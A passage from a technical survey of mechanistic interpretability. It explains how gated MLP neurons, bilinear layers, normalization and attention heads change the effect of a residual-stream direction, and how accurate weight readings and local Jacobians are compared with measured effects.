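Many transcoder features resemble these half-neurons. The paper defines a neuron feature as one whose encoder vector is close to w_up + w_gate or w_up − w_gate for some neuron, and whose decoder vector is close to that neuron's output vector. In one Gemma 3 4B transcoder, at about two thirds of the model's depth, neuron features made up 8.9 percent of the dictionary but 63.8 percent of feature activations. They also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's local agreement with the MLP. In layer 22, the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP was about 0.3.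 The neuron features alone gave the same value, while the other features alone gave about 0.05.

This partly explains why fixed weights are easier to interpret in a transcoder. A neuron feature with encoder w_up + w_gate adds d's dot products with w_up and w_gate to give a single number, p + q. This sum is appropriate when g and u are both large and positive, but it is a poor guide to what the neuron does otherwise. The typical neuron feature in layer 22 was active only about a third as often as its neuron.

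### Classifying neurons by their weights

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, computed the cosines among each neuron's three weight vectors in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They found that w_gate and w_up were nearly perpendicular in most neurons, so a direction's product with one generally doesn't predict its product with the other.

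They then sorted neurons into six classes, counting a cosine as clearly nonzero if its absolute value was above 0.5. For the gate, they used only the cosine's absolute value, because flipping the signs of w_up and w_out together leaves the neuron unchanged.

| Cosine of w_up and w_out | w_gate similar to w_out or its opposite | w_gate not similar to w_out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly positive | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
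| Clearly negative | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Near zero | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

A conditional enrichment neuron adds more of the direction its up weights respond to if a different direction opens its gate. A conditional depletion neuron removes some of the direction its up weights respond to, also if a different direction opens its gate. In a proportional change neuron, the gate and output directions match, and the up reading determines how much of that direction the neuron adds or subtracts.

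In OLMo-7B, about 55 percent of neurons were of the orthogonal output type and 35 percent of the conditional enrichment type. Conditional depletion made up 3.5 percent, and the two unconditional types together about 0.3 percent. In all 12 models, conditional enrichment was most common in the early-middle layers, while the last layers tended toward depletion. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related information to a concept, such as "Dublin" to "Ireland", and that the later ones remove information that the model doesn't need to predict the next token. They had not yet tested this by ablation.

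In one example from OLMo-7B, a proportional change neuron in layer 30 promotes the token "when". Its up weights respond to words about time, and its gate opens when the residual stream does not already contain "when". A direction for time-related words therefore makes the model more likely to predict "when" if the gate is open, but has little effect through this neuron if the gate is nearly closed.

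Perpendicular weight vectors can still respond to the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and explain it with an example in a plane. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If one is the gate vector and the other the up vector, both readings are positive in only a quarter of the plane, so the neuron can detect a concept more precisely than with a single vector. In a conditional enrichment neuron in layer 28, the gate and up vectors both respond to "well", and the strongest activation in the sample was on "Oh" in a text that continued with "Oh, well".

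For a double-checking neuron, the concept's direction has sizable p and q of the same sign. If w_gate and w_up are perpendicular and have length 1, the product p q is largest for the direction halfway between them. The second-order term therefore matters most for the concept the neuron detects, so a local effect measured when the concept is absent can greatly understate the effect when it is present.

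Gerstner and Schütze chose their six detailed examples because they expected them to be interpretable, and all six came from the last few layers. They classify neurons by their weights, but whether a neuron acts as its class suggests depends on the sign of the gate.

### When the gate is negative

The SiLU is slightly negative for negative inputs, so a negative gate flips the sign of the neuron's output. For example, if w_up and w_out in a conditional enrichment neuron are the same unit vector, the neuron adds 3.93 times its up reading in that direction at g = 4. At g = −1 it subtracts 0.27 times the reading, so it acts as a weak depletion neuron.

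To study such cases, Gerstner and Schütze (2026, *GLUScope*) built a tool that shows examples separately for the four sign combinations of g and u. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded, for every neuron, how often each combination occurred and the strongest examples.

One depletion neuron in the last layer, for example, has an output vector that corresponds to "again" and gate and up vectors that both correspond to its opposite. On 67.7 percent of tokens, g was positive and u was negative, although the weights suggest that the two will usually have the same sign. The next token in this case was often an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Both g and u were negative on 17.3 percent of tokens, and the strongest of these activations often occurred where "again" was the correct or a plausible next token, as after "once". Here the neuron reinforced "again", although its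 weights fit the pattern of a neuron that removes the direction it detects.

The formula for the local effect shows how the same direction can have such different effects. Taken as the output direction, "again" has a cosine of −0.72 with the gate vector and −0.85 with the up vector. The table assumes weight vectors of length 1 and readings of size 1, so its values are only illustrative.

| g | u | Neuron's output | Effect per unit of a small step toward "again" |
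| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | −1.29 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.73 | +0.05 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.27 | +0.18 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.27 | +0.28 |

Under the weight-based label "depletion", the effect should be negative, but it is negative only in the first row. In the second row, the most common combination for this neuron, the two terms nearly cancel, and which term is larger depends on the sizes of the readings. At g = 4 and u = −1, the effect would be −2.60.

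A conventional list of top activations would have missed the reinforcing case, because the neuron's output never exceeded 1.58 when both readings were negative, while its overall range was −5.12 to 3.48.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that negative gate readings are uncommon in most neurons. This need not conflict with their importance here, because the paper concentrates on large activations, which a negative gate can hardly produce. A GELU never falls below about −0.17, so a GeGLU neuron with a negative gate needs an up reading of about 6 to reach an output of size 1, and about 29 to reach 5. Even for the "again" neuron, the gate was positive on most tokens. Gerstner and Schütze also found a strong negative correlation between the cosine of a neuron's w_up and w_out and how often its gate was positive, so the neurons whose weights look most like enrichment tend to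 have negative gates more often.

Neurons with closed gates each output little, but their outputs can add up. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) examines how an MLP cancels part of what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream. It sorts neurons by whether their gate is open or closed on the given input, and by whether their weights suggest that they strengthen or weaken the signal they read. In every gated model studied, strengthening neurons with closed gates accounted for 71 to 140 percent of the net cancellation. The figure can exceed 100 percent because strengthening neurons with open gates amplify the same signal, which offsets some of the cancellation. A prediction based on the weights alone, ignoring the gate, would be that both groups amplify the signal.

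That study also helps estimate how many neurons a realistic step pushes across a threshold, which activation counts don't measure. Removing the earlier layer's contribution switched 9 to 13 percent of the neurons between open and closed. These neurons carried only 3.4 to 6.0 percent of the total activation size, so the gates kept their sign for most of the layer's activity.

The reversal can persist after averaging over text. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) compared each neuron's output vector with its input weights and its average gradient. In the ungated GELU models they trained, the activation's average slope was positive for nearly every neuron, so the weights usually gave the correct sign. The gradient of a gated neuron includes the gate's output, which is negative on average if the gate is usually closed. As Oh and colleagues point out, the weights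 and the average gradient can then give opposite signs.

Some evidence also suggests that negative gates have specialized uses. Kong and colleagues damaged the grammar of gated models by zeroing negative pre-activations in selected neurons. For comparison, they did the same to many more ordinary neurons, matching the two edits by how much they raised perplexity. The edit to ordinary neurons largely spared grammar but did more damage on other benchmarks. A researcher who treated every negative gate as closed would miss both effects.

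### Bilinear MLPs

A bilinear MLP is a gated MLP without the activation function, so each neuron's output is the product g u. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) reports that such layers do better at language modeling than ReLU MLPs and only slightly worse than SwiGLU. Bilinear layers also make it possible to state exactly what the weights determine and what the input determines.

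Choose an output direction r, such as the unembedding vector of a token. Each neuron contributes (r · w_out)(w_gate · x)(w_up · x) to the output along r. The sum over neurons has the form xᵀM x, where M is a matrix that depends only on the weights and r. Since xᵀM x is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀMᵀx. One can therefore replace M with the symmetric matrix B = ½(M + Mᵀ) without changing any output. A step of size a along d then changes the output by

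(x + a d)ᵀB(x + a d) − xᵀB x = 2a dᵀB x + a² dᵀB d

This is exact for every step size. The weights alone determine the vector B d and dᵀB d, the part of the effect that doesn't depend on the input. The local effect of d is twice the dot product of B d with x, so B d is the second direction on which the effect depends. For a single neuron with r · w_out = 1, 2B d is p w_up + q w_gate, so a direction that affects only the gate has an effect proportional to the up reading. An attention score is also a product of two readings, but usually of two different tokens.

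If B d = 0, d has no effect on the output along r, for any input or step size. Otherwise, the effect can be positive, negative or zero, depending on x. Replacing x with −x reverses the sign of the local effect but leaves the original output unchanged.

Because B is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors v_1, v_2, … with real eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2, …, and the output along r is

λ_1 (v_1 · x)² + λ_2 (v_2 · x)² + …

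The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the input directions that can matter most for this output, and finding them requires no input data. Pearce and colleagues first tried this on classifiers of handwritten digits. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5 were large, and the leading eigenvectors detected pieces of the digit, such as its top stroke. They also used eigenvectors to construct patterns that made the classifier mistake other digits for a chosen one. Constructing these patterns required no training and no runs of the model.

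In language models, the output directions came from SAEs. Across three bilinear transformers, approximations with a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's actual activation. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. These figures include only tokens where the feature was active, and correlations on inactive tokens were generally lower.

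They describe in detail one circuit from a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories. An output feature in layer 4 is active on negations such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". In the weights, input features for negation have strong positive interactions with input features that promote negative words, but neither kind interacts much with itself. The output feature activates only when both kinds are present, so a negation can turn a prediction of "bad" into a prediction of "good".

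The matrix for this output feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and the sentiment and negation features lie roughly along the diagonals between their eigenvectors. To see what this implies, let s be the unit vector halfway between the two eigenvectors, which represents negative sentiment, and n the perpendicular diagonal, which represents negation. With only these two eigenvalues, sᵀB s = −0.02 and sᵀB n = 0.64. For an input with no prior component along s, adding a step of size a along s changes the output by

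1.28 a (n · x) − 0.02 a²

With a = 2, the change is −0.08 if n · x = 0 and 5.04 if n · x = 2. The weights show that the effect of sentiment depends on negation and give the factor of 1.28, but the text determines whether a negation is present. The approximation is also incomplete. Its correlation with the feature's actual activation was 0.66 overall and 0.76 when the feature was active.

This method doesn't transfer directly to existing SwiGLU models. When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the bilinear formula is a good approximation. But at g = −4, a bilinear neuron outputs −4u, while a SwiGLU neuron outputs only −0.07u. A matrix B built from SwiGLU weights would therefore greatly exaggerate the contribution of every neuron whose gate is well below zero.

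## How normalization and attention rescale or redirect the effect

The formulas so far multiplied W_in by the residual vector x, but a transformer normalizes x first, so the next weight matrix receives a vector of roughly constant length. Attention layers also normalize their input, then combine information from many token positions in proportions that depend on the text. Normalization and attention can both change the size of a direction's effect, and sometimes its sign, without any change to the weights.

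### How normalization changes a step

The Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides x by the root mean square of its entries:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = ‖x‖/√n

Here n is the number of dimensions, γ is a learned vector of gains, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. GPT-2 and the Pythia models use the older LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned bias at the end.

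Researchers can fold LayerNorm's gains γ, bias and mean subtraction into neighboring matrices, but not its division, because the divisor changes with x (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) derives the folded weights for the unembedding. If w_t is the row for token t and P is the projection that subtracts the mean, the folded row is P(γ ⊙ w_t). The token's logit is the dot product of this row with x, divided by the scale of x, plus a constant. A weight reading should use folded weights, so W_in refers to the folded matrix from here on.

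What remains is the division. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, gives its Jacobian, where x̂ = x/‖x‖ is the direction in which the stream currently points:

J_norm(x) = (√n/‖x‖)(I − x̂x̂ᵀ)

Because of the factor √n/‖x‖, the same small step has a tenth of the effect when the stream vector x is ten times longer. The matrix I − x̂x̂ᵀ removes the part of the step parallel to x, because a step along x only changes the length of x, which normalization undoes exactly. LayerNorm also removes the direction whose entries are all equal, and *KiteNorm* (2026) proves that the two removed directions are perpendicular.

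For a neuron with input weights w_j, the local effect of d on the pre-activation is therefore

(√n/‖x‖) [w_j · d − (x̂ · d)(w_j · x̂)]

The weight reading is only the first term in the bracket. If w_j · d = 0.2, x̂ · d = 0.5 and w_j · x̂ = 1, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the step lowers the pre-activation even though the weight reading is positive. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to x, which keeps the second term small. The second term matters more when d makes up much of the stream. If d has a cosine of 0.9 with x, the projection leaves only 44 percent of d's length.

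Everett explains that in networks at the start of training, the stream gets longer with depth because each block adds an output of roughly fixed size that is nearly perpendicular to it. The length grows with the square root of the number of blocks, so later blocks respond less and less to a given step. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that in a trained model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average length rises from about 10 at the start of the network to nearly 1,000 at the end. With equal weights, a step of fixed size would then have about 1 percent as much effect in the last layers as in the first. Comparing ‖W_in d‖ between layers is therefore misleading unless one divides by the typical length of the stream at each layer and uses each feature's own typical step size.

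Lengths also differ between tokens in the same layer. Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's vector in GPT-2 models is typically close to ten times as long as the others. In GPT-2 Medium, one attention layer increases this vector's length from about 500 to 3,600. A direction would therefore have about a tenth of the effect at the first position that it has elsewhere.

The part of d that normalization removes can still affect later layers, because in today's standard design the residual connection carries x around each normalization unchanged. A later layer can read that part of d once the residual stream points in a different direction.

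### Directions that the next matrix barely reads

A direction can also affect a neuron when its product with the neuron's weights is zero, because normalization divides by the stream's length. Suppose the stream x has length 10 and w · x = 8, so that the neuron's input after normalization is 0.8, leaving out the factor √n. Let d be perpendicular to both x and w. The weight reading, w · d, and the local effect are then both zero, but a step of size 10 along d increases the stream's length to 14.1 and reduces the neuron's input by 29 percent, to 0.57. The input to every other neuron whose weights are perpendicular to d falls by the same percentage.

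Normalization weakens the earlier guarantee for ungated MLPs that a small ‖W_in d‖ limits the MLP's response to d. The limit applies to steps in the normalized input, but a large step along d in the residual stream can change all the pre-activations by changing the normalization's divisor.

Some language models have neurons that act mainly through the final LayerNorm. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last MLP, which have unusually long output vectors but barely change the logits relative to each other. Training usually penalizes large weights, so vectors this long probably have a use. The unembedding stretches some directions of the residual stream much more than others. In GPT-2 Small, it shrinks about a dozen of its 768 singular directions to almost nothing, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into these.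 When such a neuron is active, the residual stream vector gets longer, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together. The model becomes less confident but mostly keeps the same top token.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens and measured the change in the model's loss. They did this once with LayerNorm running normally and once with its divisor held at the original value. For 100 random neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, they differed substantially, and in some cases fixing the divisor left only a small fraction of the total effect.

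When GPT-2 Small processes a 100-token passage twice in a row, its predictions become very confident the second time. Stolfo and colleagues capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first pass, and the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell by up to 70 percent. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating entropy neurons also changes whether a model relies on its prompt or on knowledge from training, more often than ablating random neurons does.

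The directions that the unembedding stretches least can also affect the output without changing the normalization divisor. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) took the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. Holding the normalization scale fixed, Xu replaced the final state's component along these directions with its average and compared the result with random changes of the same length. The replacement moved the logits less than the random changes did, but it changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much on average.

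A norm such as ‖W_U d‖, where W_U is the unembedding matrix, counts every token in the vocabulary equally, but the prediction depends mostly on differences among a few plausible tokens, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". Xu found that, along the directions studied, the two leading candidates differ far more than the vocabulary as a whole does. However, in only 47 to 68 percent of documents, depending on the model, did changes along these directions alter the total prediction more than random changes did, and a minority of texts account for much of the average effect. Xu's set of directions is larger than the one in the entropy-neuron work, which used about 1 percent of the dimensions in LLaMA2 7B, so the two findings don't conflict.

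### What happens when LayerNorm is gone

Comparing a model with a version that has no normalization can show how much normalization distorts weight readings. Baroni and colleagues produced such versions of all four GPT-2 models, which range from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the divisor in one LayerNorm at a time with a constant and fine-tuned the model between replacements. On a filtered text collection, the finished models' loss was only 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model.

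They then tested direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the unembedding and uses the divisor from the original run. This method reads the component's effect from the weights at the model's last step, with a correction for the length of the stream on the current input. They compared the result with the actual direct effect, measured by subtracting the component from the final residual vector and recomputing the normalization. Across all attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49 percent of the average effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent. It was 58 percent in a copy that kept LayerNorm but had the same amount of fine-tuning as the model without it. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero because the remaining path is linear.

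The whole 49 percent comes from the change in the divisor when a head's output disappears. But a head's output is a fairly large part of the stream. A single SAE feature usually changes the stream's length less, so the error for one feature is probably smaller.

Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by a gradient to estimate the effect of that change. Baroni and colleagues compared estimated and actual effects on 480 prompts in which the model has to name the right one of two people. Removing LayerNorm did not improve the estimates, although LayerNorm could have explained their errors because its gradient vanishes along x. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. A forum post by the same team, also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, concludes that other nonlinearities, such as the MLPs and attention's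 softmax, must be the main limit on the estimates' accuracy.

Experiments on the same models confirm the account of entropy neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, the three strongest entropy neurons could still be identified from their weights after LayerNorm was removed, but replacing their activations with averages no longer affected the loss. The forum post also reports that these neurons matter much less in the largest GPT-2 models, even with LayerNorm in place.

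These are small models by current standards, and the conference version of the paper has the more cautious title *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) repeated the removal on another model of GPT-2's size, replacing all 25 normalizations, which raised the loss by 0.0087. The procedure also changes the weights, so even an exact analysis of the new model applies only approximately to the old one. Baroni and colleagues found, for example, that their modified models were noticeably overconfident.

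### Where a head looks and what it copies

Attention adds a dependence on other tokens. For each token position i, an attention head gives every position j up to and including i a score, converts the scores into attention weights that sum to one, and adds up what it copies from each position in those proportions. With x_i and x_j now standing for the normalized vectors,

s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d_h

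output_i = Σ_j α_ij W_O W_V x_j

where d_h is the number of dimensions in the head and the weights α_ij are the softmax of the scores. Elhage and colleagues call the first formula the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head looks, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there. The vector W_Q x_i is the query, and W_K x_j is the key.

Suppose that we add a step a d at position j. The key changes by a W_K d, and the score changes by exactly

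a (W_Q x_i) · (W_K d) / √d_h

The norm ‖W_K d‖ leaves out the query, which multiplies the effect of a step along d on the attention score, much as one projection multiplies the other in a bilinear MLP. Suppose W_K d = (3, 0) and √d_h = 1. A step of size 1 then raises the score by 6 if the query is (2, 1), leaves it unchanged if the query is (0, 5), and lowers it by 6 if the query is (−2, 1). All three queries can occur in the same text, because each later token computes its own.

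The effect of a direction on the query side likewise depends on the keys. The direction changes the scores of all positions at once, but only the differences between those changes affect the attention weights. If W_Q d has the same dot product with every key, every score changes by the same amount and the weights stay the same.

### Competition between positions

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) notes that a head cannot lower all of its attention weights together, because they have to sum to one. A position can therefore gain weight only if others lose it. If position j has weight α and its score rises by δ while the other scores stay fixed, its new weight is

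α′ = α e^δ / (α e^δ + 1 − α)

The table shows the result of raising the score by 2. The last column multiplies that increase by the softmax slope at the starting point, α(1 − α).

| Weight before | Weight after | Change | Local estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | +0.006 | +0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | +0.009 | +0.020 |

The same change in score has an effect 40 to 60 times as large in the middle row as in the other two. A position's score would have to rise by about 6.9 to bring its weight from 0.001 to 0.5. Low starting weights are common because many heads put much of their attention on the first token. Baroni and colleagues found that the first token received at least 30 percent of the attention in 55 percent of heads in the original GPT-2 Medium.

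A change in attention matters only if it changes what the head copies. Let v_j = W_O W_V x_j be the vector that the head copies from position j, and let v̄ be the weighted average of what it copies from the other positions. The other positions keep their proportions relative to each other, so if v_j itself stays the same, the head's output changes by

(α′ − α)(v_j − v̄)

If position j holds the same information as the rest, even a large shift in attention has no effect.

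*Echo* (2026) derives the general form for small steps in the query. With the keys as the rows of K and the value vectors as the rows of V, the Jacobian of the head's output is

(1/√d_h) Vᵀ (diag(α) − ααᵀ) K

In the derivative of an attention head's output with respect to its query, the softmax Jacobian sits between K and V and plays the same role as the activation slopes in an MLP. It approaches zero when the head puts nearly all its weight on one position, so small changes in the query then have almost no effect, however large the products with K and V are.

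### The attention weight as a multiplier

A direction can also act through the OV circuit, as part of what the head copies. With the attention weights held fixed, adding a d at position j changes the head's output at position i by a α_ij W_O W_V d. The model's weights alone determine W_O W_V d, but the attention weight α_ij scales it. The same step therefore has 900 times the effect when the attention weight is 0.9 as when it is 0.001. *Circuit Insights* traces one token's contribution to a later feature using a formula with the same two factors, an attention weight and a projection through the OV matrices.

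The same direction often acts through both the QK and OV circuits of an attention head. Suppose that adding a direction d at one position raises what the head copies from that position, measured along some output direction, from 0 to 1. Suppose also that d raises the position's attention score by 2 and that no other position contributes to that output. If the attention weight starts at 0.5, holding attention fixed gives an effect of 0.5, while the actual effect is 0.88. If it starts at 0.001, the estimate is 0.001 and the actual effect is about seven times as large. Attribution graphs that freeze attention patterns leave out the part of the effect that comes from the change in attention.

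### Explaining attention scores through pairs of features

Since the score depends on two vectors, one can split both of them into SAE features. Liu and Deng write the score as a sum over all pairs, where feature m is active at the query position and feature n at the key position:

s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n f_m(x_i) f_n(x_j) (W_Q d_m) · (W_K d_n) / √d_h + bias terms

An exact sum also includes terms for the SAE's reconstruction error. The dot product in each term is fixed and can be computed in advance. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) did this for features from a crosscoder, an SAE variant trained on several layers together, and found that the interactions were quite sparse. The weights thus show which pairs of features could interact, and the text determines which of them do. In models with rotary position embeddings, which are common today, the coefficients also depend on the tokens'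 positions.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this decomposition to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They asked the model to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to the same question with "red". Some heads, which they call concordance heads, attended from the color back to "banana" when the two matched. Others, the discordance heads, did so when they didn't match. In the concordance heads, features for "banana" raised the attention score when paired with "yellow" features and lowered it when paired with "red" features. In the discordance heads, the signs were reversed. In both kinds of head, the effect of the key-side "banana" direction changed sign with the query, so a weight reading of that direction alone could not have given the sign.

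They confirmed the account by intervening only on the query side. In the yellow version, they suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one to the query input of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

In another case, the model had to complete a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the prompt. An earlier graph with frozen attention showed that the model copied "Sally" but not why it attended to that name. With the new method, Kamath and colleagues found that features for names of aunts and uncles on the "Sally" token helped attract the attention. When they removed these features only from the keys of about 3 to 10 percent of the heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. They needed fewer than half as many heads if they froze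 the attention of the rest. They suspect that other heads otherwise compensate. If so, a test on a single head could understate how much a direction matters there.

The method explains attention scores but not attention weights. To learn why a head attended more to one position than another, a researcher must compare the scores of the competing positions by hand. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the method showed that a "correct answer" feature on the option "1945" raised heads' attention scores for that option. It could not show in detail how the model computed that feature, because the inputs from other tokens were in the SAEs' reconstruction error. Kamath and colleagues also did not determine how position affects which token a head attends to, for example when a prompt contains several aunts.

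The weights were very informative in one case from later work with the same decomposition. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied a head that attends from a country to places outside it. Across 185 sentences that each listed four cities from one country and one foreign city, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities 98 percent of the time. Countries and their own cities had an average cosine of 0.17 in the residual stream, but −0.47 after the head's query and key projections, with the average over countries and over cities subtracted. The query and key weights together therefore correctly indicate lower attention to a country's own cities, although similarity in the residual stream would suggest the opposite.

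On ordinary text, the same head was much harder to understand. In one passage, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". The strongest feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had written the Zambian feature onto "a" after attending to the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

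Explanations of single examples also don't establish a general rule. Another head attends from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them. Luger and colleagues ran the model on each year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed prompt and found that the head attends strongly to the "1" only for years up to 1986, although the feature pairs on individual examples had suggested that it does so for the whole range.

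## What a local Jacobian corrects and where it fails

To compute a local Jacobian, a researcher runs the model on one text, stores the activations, and differentiates a later quantity F at the stored values. If F is a single number, such as a token's logit, one backward pass gives its derivative with respect to every entry of the activation vector x. The dot product of this gradient with d is the local effect of d on F, and the same gradient can be reused for every feature in an SAE's dictionary. If F has many entries, each needs its own backward pass, which yields one row of the Jacobian.

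A local Jacobian supplies the slopes and gates that a weight reading leaves out. In an ungated MLP, the stored pre-activations determine each neuron's slope. In a gated MLP, the stored gate and up readings determine the factors that multiply the direction's dot products with each neuron's gate and up weights. The Jacobian doesn't account for how these slopes and factors change during a step along the direction.

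### A step that switches a neuron on

In the earlier two-neuron example, both output weights are 1, the products with d are 2 and 0.5, and the pre-activations are −5 and 1. A step of 3 along d raises the pre-activations to 1 and 2.5, so the output rises from 1 to 3.5, a change of 2.5. The local slope is 0.5 because only neuron 2 is active at the start, so it predicts a change of 1.5, while the composed weights predict 7.5.

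| Step | Local slope × step | True change | Composed weights × step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The Jacobian is exact up to a step of 2.5, where neuron 1 reaches its threshold. At a step of 5, the Jacobian and the composed weights are equally far off. For longer steps the composed weights predict better, because neuron 1 is active for most of the step. The Jacobian therefore predicts better than the weights only if the step is short compared with the distance to the relevant thresholds.

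### One feature with many gradients

In January 2024, a small research team tried linearization on two toy language models with GELU neurons, one with one layer and one with two. They took SAE features from the MLPs and differentiated each feature's value before the SAE's ReLU with respect to the MLP's input at one token, which gave a vector in the residual stream. They multiplied this vector by the embedding matrix to predict which tokens would activate the feature. The method takes the GELU slopes from that one input and everything else from the weights.

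Linearizing one feature revealed an input that the usual list of top examples had missed. The feature responded mainly to an opening parenthesis followed by a quotation mark, as in computer code. The linearized feature also gave a high score to the Hindi character ह, which seemed like a bug. But when the team put the character into a prompt, the feature did activate, though less strongly.

The gradients were much less stable for inputs that did not activate the feature. In the two-layer model, the team studied a feature for the quotation mark that opens a value in a Python dictionary. They computed its gradient on 48 examples spread about evenly across the range of feature scores. The mean cosine between gradients was 0.70 among the 24 highest-scoring examples and 0.31 among the 24 lowest. It was only 0.11 between the two groups, so a gradient from an example where the feature is active is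 a poor guide to what would raise its score elsewhere.

Interventions led to the same conclusion. The team added each feature direction from the first MLP to the second MLP's input, one at a time, and compared the change in the dictionary feature with the linear prediction. The predictions were very good on a prompt that strongly activated the feature and useless on one that did not.

In another experiment, they used the one-layer model's feature for 't, the ending of words like "doesn't". They computed the feature's gradient on an example that strongly activated it, then added this vector to the MLP's input at the last word of five prompts, each made of "The quick brown fox" and a different final word. If the MLP were linear, the feature would increase by the same amount for every word.

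| Last word | Score before | Score after | Increase | Cosine, normalization frozen | Cosine, normalization differentiated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| testing | −1.45 | 1.44 | 2.89 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | −0.95 | 2.46 | 3.41 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| eat | −0.64 | 3.72 | 4.36 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 1.11 | 6.16 | 5.05 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 2.52 | 8.63 | 6.11 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The cosines compare the gradient at each word with the gradient at "doesn't". The vector raised the score in all five cases, but by more than twice as much for "dont" as for "testing".

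The sign of the gradient did not always match the effect of a full step. For the dictionary feature, the linear method ranked several unrelated tokens at the top, including "corro" and "VERY". The team tested them by changing the token that the second MLP received directly from the embedding, while every other component still received the original quotation mark. Switching to "corro" raised the feature by 0.11. Moving a short way from the quotation mark's embedding toward that of "VERY" also raised it, but further along the feature stopped rising and then began to fall. The gradient correctly described the effect of a short move, but no text contains an embedding partway between two tokens.

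Linearization also missed an effect of attention on the 't feature. On one example, the estimated contributions of the attention heads, excluding the first token, added up to only 0.34, so attention seemed irrelevant. The team then replaced the attention output with the output from a prompt where the feature was inactive, and the feature's activation changed by 1.12. The two numbers have different baselines, so linearization error may not account for the whole gap. But the replacement changes which slopes apply inside the MLP, while the linear estimate holds them fixed.

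### Freezing the normalization

A gradient through LayerNorm loses the part of a direction that is parallel to the residual stream, so researchers sometimes freeze the divisor, treating it as a constant. In the table above, freezing makes the gradients much more similar across inputs, which is why the team recommended it.

However, more consistent gradients were not always more accurate. The team also set the token embedding or the attention output to zero and compared the resulting change in each feature with the linear estimate. Differentiating through LayerNorm and freezing it both worked well for the code feature. Differentiating worked better for the 't feature. Freezing worked better for a feature that responds to "is" in religious and political texts, and slightly better for the strongest examples of the dictionary feature. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples covered the dictionary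 feature's whole range.

A feature for the phrase "it is" shows that a sensible-looking list of tokens is weak evidence that a linearization is accurate. With the LayerNorm divisor frozen, the feature's top token was "is", while differentiating through LayerNorm produced mostly unrelated tokens. But in the ablation test, the version with the unrelated tokens agreed closely with the measured effects, and the frozen version failed completely. Normalization probably matters less for single directions in larger models, because one token's embedding makes up less of the residual stream.

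### Why a Jacobian can work well across one MLP

The best results for local Jacobians come from a more controlled setting. Farnik and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on the input x and the output y of single MLPs in Pythia models. On each token, each SAE keeps only its k most active features, usually with k = 32. The training loss, with constant factors left out, is

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ_i Σ_j |J_ij|

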